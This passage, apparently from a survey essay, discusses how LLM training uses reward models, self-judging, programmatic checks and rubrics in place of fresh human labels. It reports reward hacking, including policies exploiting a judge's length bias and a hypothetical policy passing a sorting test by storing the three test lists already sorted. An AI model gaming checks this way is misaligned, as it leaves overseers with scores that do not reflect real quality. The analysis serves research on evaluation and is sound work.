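A judge from outside the project, however, may add information that D lacks. If a much larger model labels the outputs, its judgments draw on its own training data, which may already include human preferences that the smaller project never collected.

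### When the policy exploits the judge

The curve that Gao and colleagues measured should apply to any fixed judge that a policy trains against, whether or not people supplied the judge's training data. Dong and colleagues' results contain several signs of this curve.

Their reward model gave slightly higher scores to longer responses, with an average correlation of 0.06 between score and length, compared with 0.19 for UltraRM-13B. Even this weaker bias grew over the rounds, and the final policy wrote much longer responses than the supervised model. The team then subtracted 0.001 points per character from the reward, and responses became 42% shorter. The score on AlpacaEval 2 rose, but the score on Arena-Hard, which has no correction for length, fell by seven points.

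A policy trained for three rounds on fresh samples judged by UltraRM-13B scored lower on AlpacaEval 2 than one trained with DPO on a fixed dataset. It also wrote the longest responses of all and did worse on most of the academic tests. Dong and colleagues suspect that UltraRM-13B rewarded code with many comments, which can look helpful but people find useless. Training against UltraRM-13B went more smoothly than training against the better reward model, perhaps because a simple bias is easier to learn.

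The judges used for evaluation were also a problem. The team could train a policy that scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 35.7 on Arena-Hard, well above the model they released, but its performance on academic tests dropped significantly. Changing the GPT judge's configuration raised the released model's AlpacaEval score from 31.3 to 37.2. Although the project bought no new training labels, the team still relied on people to choose which model to release, by having them look at responses to randomly chosen prompts.

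### Models that grade themselves

A policy can also act as its own judge, which removes the need for a separate reward model and lets the judge improve along with the policy. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a model that reasons about audio writes K lines of reasoning for each question, and a copy of the same model compares them in pairs. Each candidate earns

R_self = (wins + ½ · ties) / (K − 1)

With five candidates, one that beats three others and loses to one earns 0.75.

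This kind of reward can't show whether the policy is improving. Each comparison is worth one point in total, as long as the verdict doesn't depend on the order of the candidates, so the average reward in a group is always one half, whether the answers are excellent or terrible. Checking whether gains last over several rounds requires a different measure.

The judge can also stay fixed while the policy changes. *What Is Missing* (2026) compares a judge frozen at the start with one that uses the policy's latest parameters. A changing judge might become more capable, but the standards the policy is trained to meet also shift. The paper hypothesizes that a fixed judge makes training more stable, even if the judge is weaker. A familiar drawback is that the policy has time to find a fixed judge's errors.

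Models that judge their own work can miss most of their mistakes. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model learned to solve mathematics problems and criticize its own work along the way. After supervised training alone, it marked only 4% of its work as wrong when 29% was wrong, so it missed more than 85% of its mistakes even if every objection was correct. When reinforcement learning also rewarded the quality of the critiques, the share it marked as wrong rose to 21%. This training depends on answers that can be checked, so it could not be used in the same way for a judge of friendliness or tact.

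Judging its own answers won't necessarily get easier as a model gets larger. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) pointed out that a more capable model is better at spotting mistakes, but the mistakes that remain in its own answers may also be subtler. Which effect is stronger probably varies by task. There is still little evidence on long runs of self-judging, and MetaRM's decline after three or four rounds is a reason not to assume that early gains will continue.

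### Answers that a program can check

Developers don't need a learned judge for some tasks. A program can compare the answer to a math problem with the known solution, or run code against tests. In Lambert's example, a user requests a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, and a simple script can check the letters.

A reward that checks whether answers are correct doesn't go out of date as the policy changes, because a correct answer is correct whichever policy wrote it. The reward doesn't extrapolate from old comparisons, so the main argument for fresh labels doesn't apply. People still have to write the problems and the checks, but they can reuse them for any number of policies.

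The policy can still exploit an incomplete check. If a program has to sort lists of numbers but the test uses only three lists, a policy could earn full marks by storing those three lists, already sorted, in the code. Someone would have to notice and write better tests, which is a kind of human correction, though one new test can rule out the trick for every later policy.

The larger limit is that scripts can check only some tasks. The script for the goldfish poem can't measure whether the poem is any good, and no script can determine whether a summary leaves out the important part or a reply to a grieving person is kind. Many of the tasks that first led researchers to learn from human comparisons still can't be checked by a script.

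Developers therefore combine checks with judges. *AudioRSI* adds the self-judged reward to one for the correct outcome:

R_total = R_outcome + α · R_self

If a correct outcome earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, then with α below 1 a wrong answer can never outscore a right one, however well either is argued. The judge only affects the choice among answers with the same outcome, which limits the damage a bad judge can do. In OpenAI's GPT-4o update, by contrast, a new signal weakened the one that had been limiting sycophancy.

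Checks also help researchers find out how far to trust a judge. *Stepwise Think-Critique* used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether individual steps in a solution were sound. On a sample of final answers, its verdicts matched the known results about 90% of the time. This is some evidence that the judge is reliable, but its accuracy on the steps, which have no answer key, could be different. The paper also reports no robust gain from using step-by-step critiques as an additional reward.

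### Written rubrics

When no program can check the answer, many recent systems give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria to apply. In *SIGMA* (2026), a model grades its own responses on one criterion at a time and is told to ignore their other qualities, so a response that does well on most criteria gets no extra credit on the rest. The reward is the share of criteria met. When grading, the model sees the prompt and the response but not the reasoning behind it. The model also grades itself against sections of a Model Spec, a document that sets out how it should behave.

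Developers can read a rubric, argue about it and correct it, whereas a reward model's parameters don't show what standard it applies. But a rubric covers only what somebody thought to include. For example, InstructGPT's explanation of why people should eat socks after meditating would have passed any rubric that asked only for a clear, helpful and polite answer.

A fixed rubric can also go out of date. Once every answer meets a criterion, it no longer separates good answers from better ones, and the policy may have learned to satisfy its wording but not its intent. Some researchers now revise rubrics during training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes EvoRubrics, which trains the policy and a rubric-writing model together, and two other systems that alternate between training the rubric writer and the judge. These methods closely resemble batched collection,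 except that a model makes the revisions.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI relied heavily on this approach to train Kimi K2, which it released in 2025. The training used explicit criteria for success, tool use and evaluation. For tasks without a checkable answer, the model compared pairs of its own responses against written criteria, and Moonshot kept updating its judgment by training it on tasks whose answers could be checked. The method depends on a model becoming better at judging work such as essays as it becomes better at recognizing correct mathematics or code. That may be true for judging care and logical consistency, but it seems less likely for taste.

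NVIDIA has continued to pay for human judgment. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is a public dataset of human preferences across a range of tasks and languages, which other developers can use to train reward models. These comparisons add human information that a self-judging model can't produce. Once published, however, they are a fixed batch about particular models' responses, so a team that uses them a year later faces the same distribution shift as any other team with old labels. Kimi K2's judge, by contrast, always evaluates the latest responses but adds no new information about what people want.

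Human and model feedback can also be combined in a single judge. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses written human critiques to improve a generative reward model, which writes out its reasons before choosing between two responses. For each pair, another model lists one to five points that a good critique should address, without seeing the human critique or choice. A third model then checks whether the reward model's critique addressed them. People take longer to write a critique than to choose between A and B, but a critique explains why one response was better, which a label alone does not.

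### Why so many projects skip human labels

Lambert describes a widespread belief that the best preference data comes from the model in training or a close relative. Models differ in how they write, so comparisons of another model's responses may provide little information about the choices that matter for this one. He adds that the need for such data isn't well documented, and much of the support comes from reports such as Anthropic's and Meta's, in which repeated rounds of labeling coincided with better models.

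If that belief is correct, the timing of human labels matters as well as their quantity, and buying them on schedule is hard. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries. A smaller one costs about $500,000, which would buy between 50,000 and 500,000 labels at $1 to $10 each. Teams often discard much of the early data while they and the vendor sort out the instructions, and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. A team that falls behind can't simply postpone the rest, because vendors assign their workers weeks or months ahead. It may have to pay people to compare responses from a model it no longer has confidence in.

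Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that was never used in a final model. A model judge is available whenever the policy is ready. For these reasons, he says, many new projects leave out human data and use AI feedback or an existing reward model. Their choice shows that human labels are expensive and awkward to buy, but it is weak evidence that the labels would not have helped.

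### A small correction, or a harder job

In current practice, human labeling has arguably become a small correction to a mostly automatic process. Dong and colleagues' reward model scored at least 480,000 responses over three rounds, while people only looked over a sample of outputs at the end. Meta's Llama 3 team kept buying human comparisons, but it also used millions of synthetic examples for programming. Lambert expects AI feedback to take over more of the work with time.

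Others would say that human judgment has moved to harder questions. Lambert says that, besides preferences, developers now use human data mainly for writing prompts and for difficult tasks at the limit of what models can do. The survey on reasoning models makes a similar point about specialized judges, such as those for medicine. Even when a model gives every score, it has learned what to reward from medical records, real conversations and the standards in a rubric, so the reward remains "human-grounded".

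The two readings are compatible because they measure different things. One doctor who writes a line in a rubric may affect a million scores, and a count of human labels would leave out almost all of that influence. A small share of human work can still be essential if nothing else can reveal an error that the policy and its judge have in common. For example, Dong and colleagues' final check involved very few human judgments, but without them the team might have released the policy with the higher benchmark scores and the weaker academic results.

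The second reading is harder to test. If late human judgments matter as much as its supporters believe, people should like a model less when it is trained without them, even if the AI feedback stays the same. A developer could test this by training one model with a few thousand expert judgments from the last rounds and another without them, then having people who did none of the labeling compare the two. None of the results above come from such an experiment on a large commercial model.

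### What developers don't disclose

Outsiders can't settle the question from published accounts. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and calls collecting good human data one of the most opaque parts of the process. A company that says it uses AI feedback could therefore be using almost no human labels or hundreds of thousands.

Knowing the balance would not be enough to judge whether people are still needed in the later rounds. Readers would also need to know when the company received the human labels, which model's outputs they covered, how often it revised its judges and rubrics, and how it checked them. Open projects publish more, but according to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both its complete human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.
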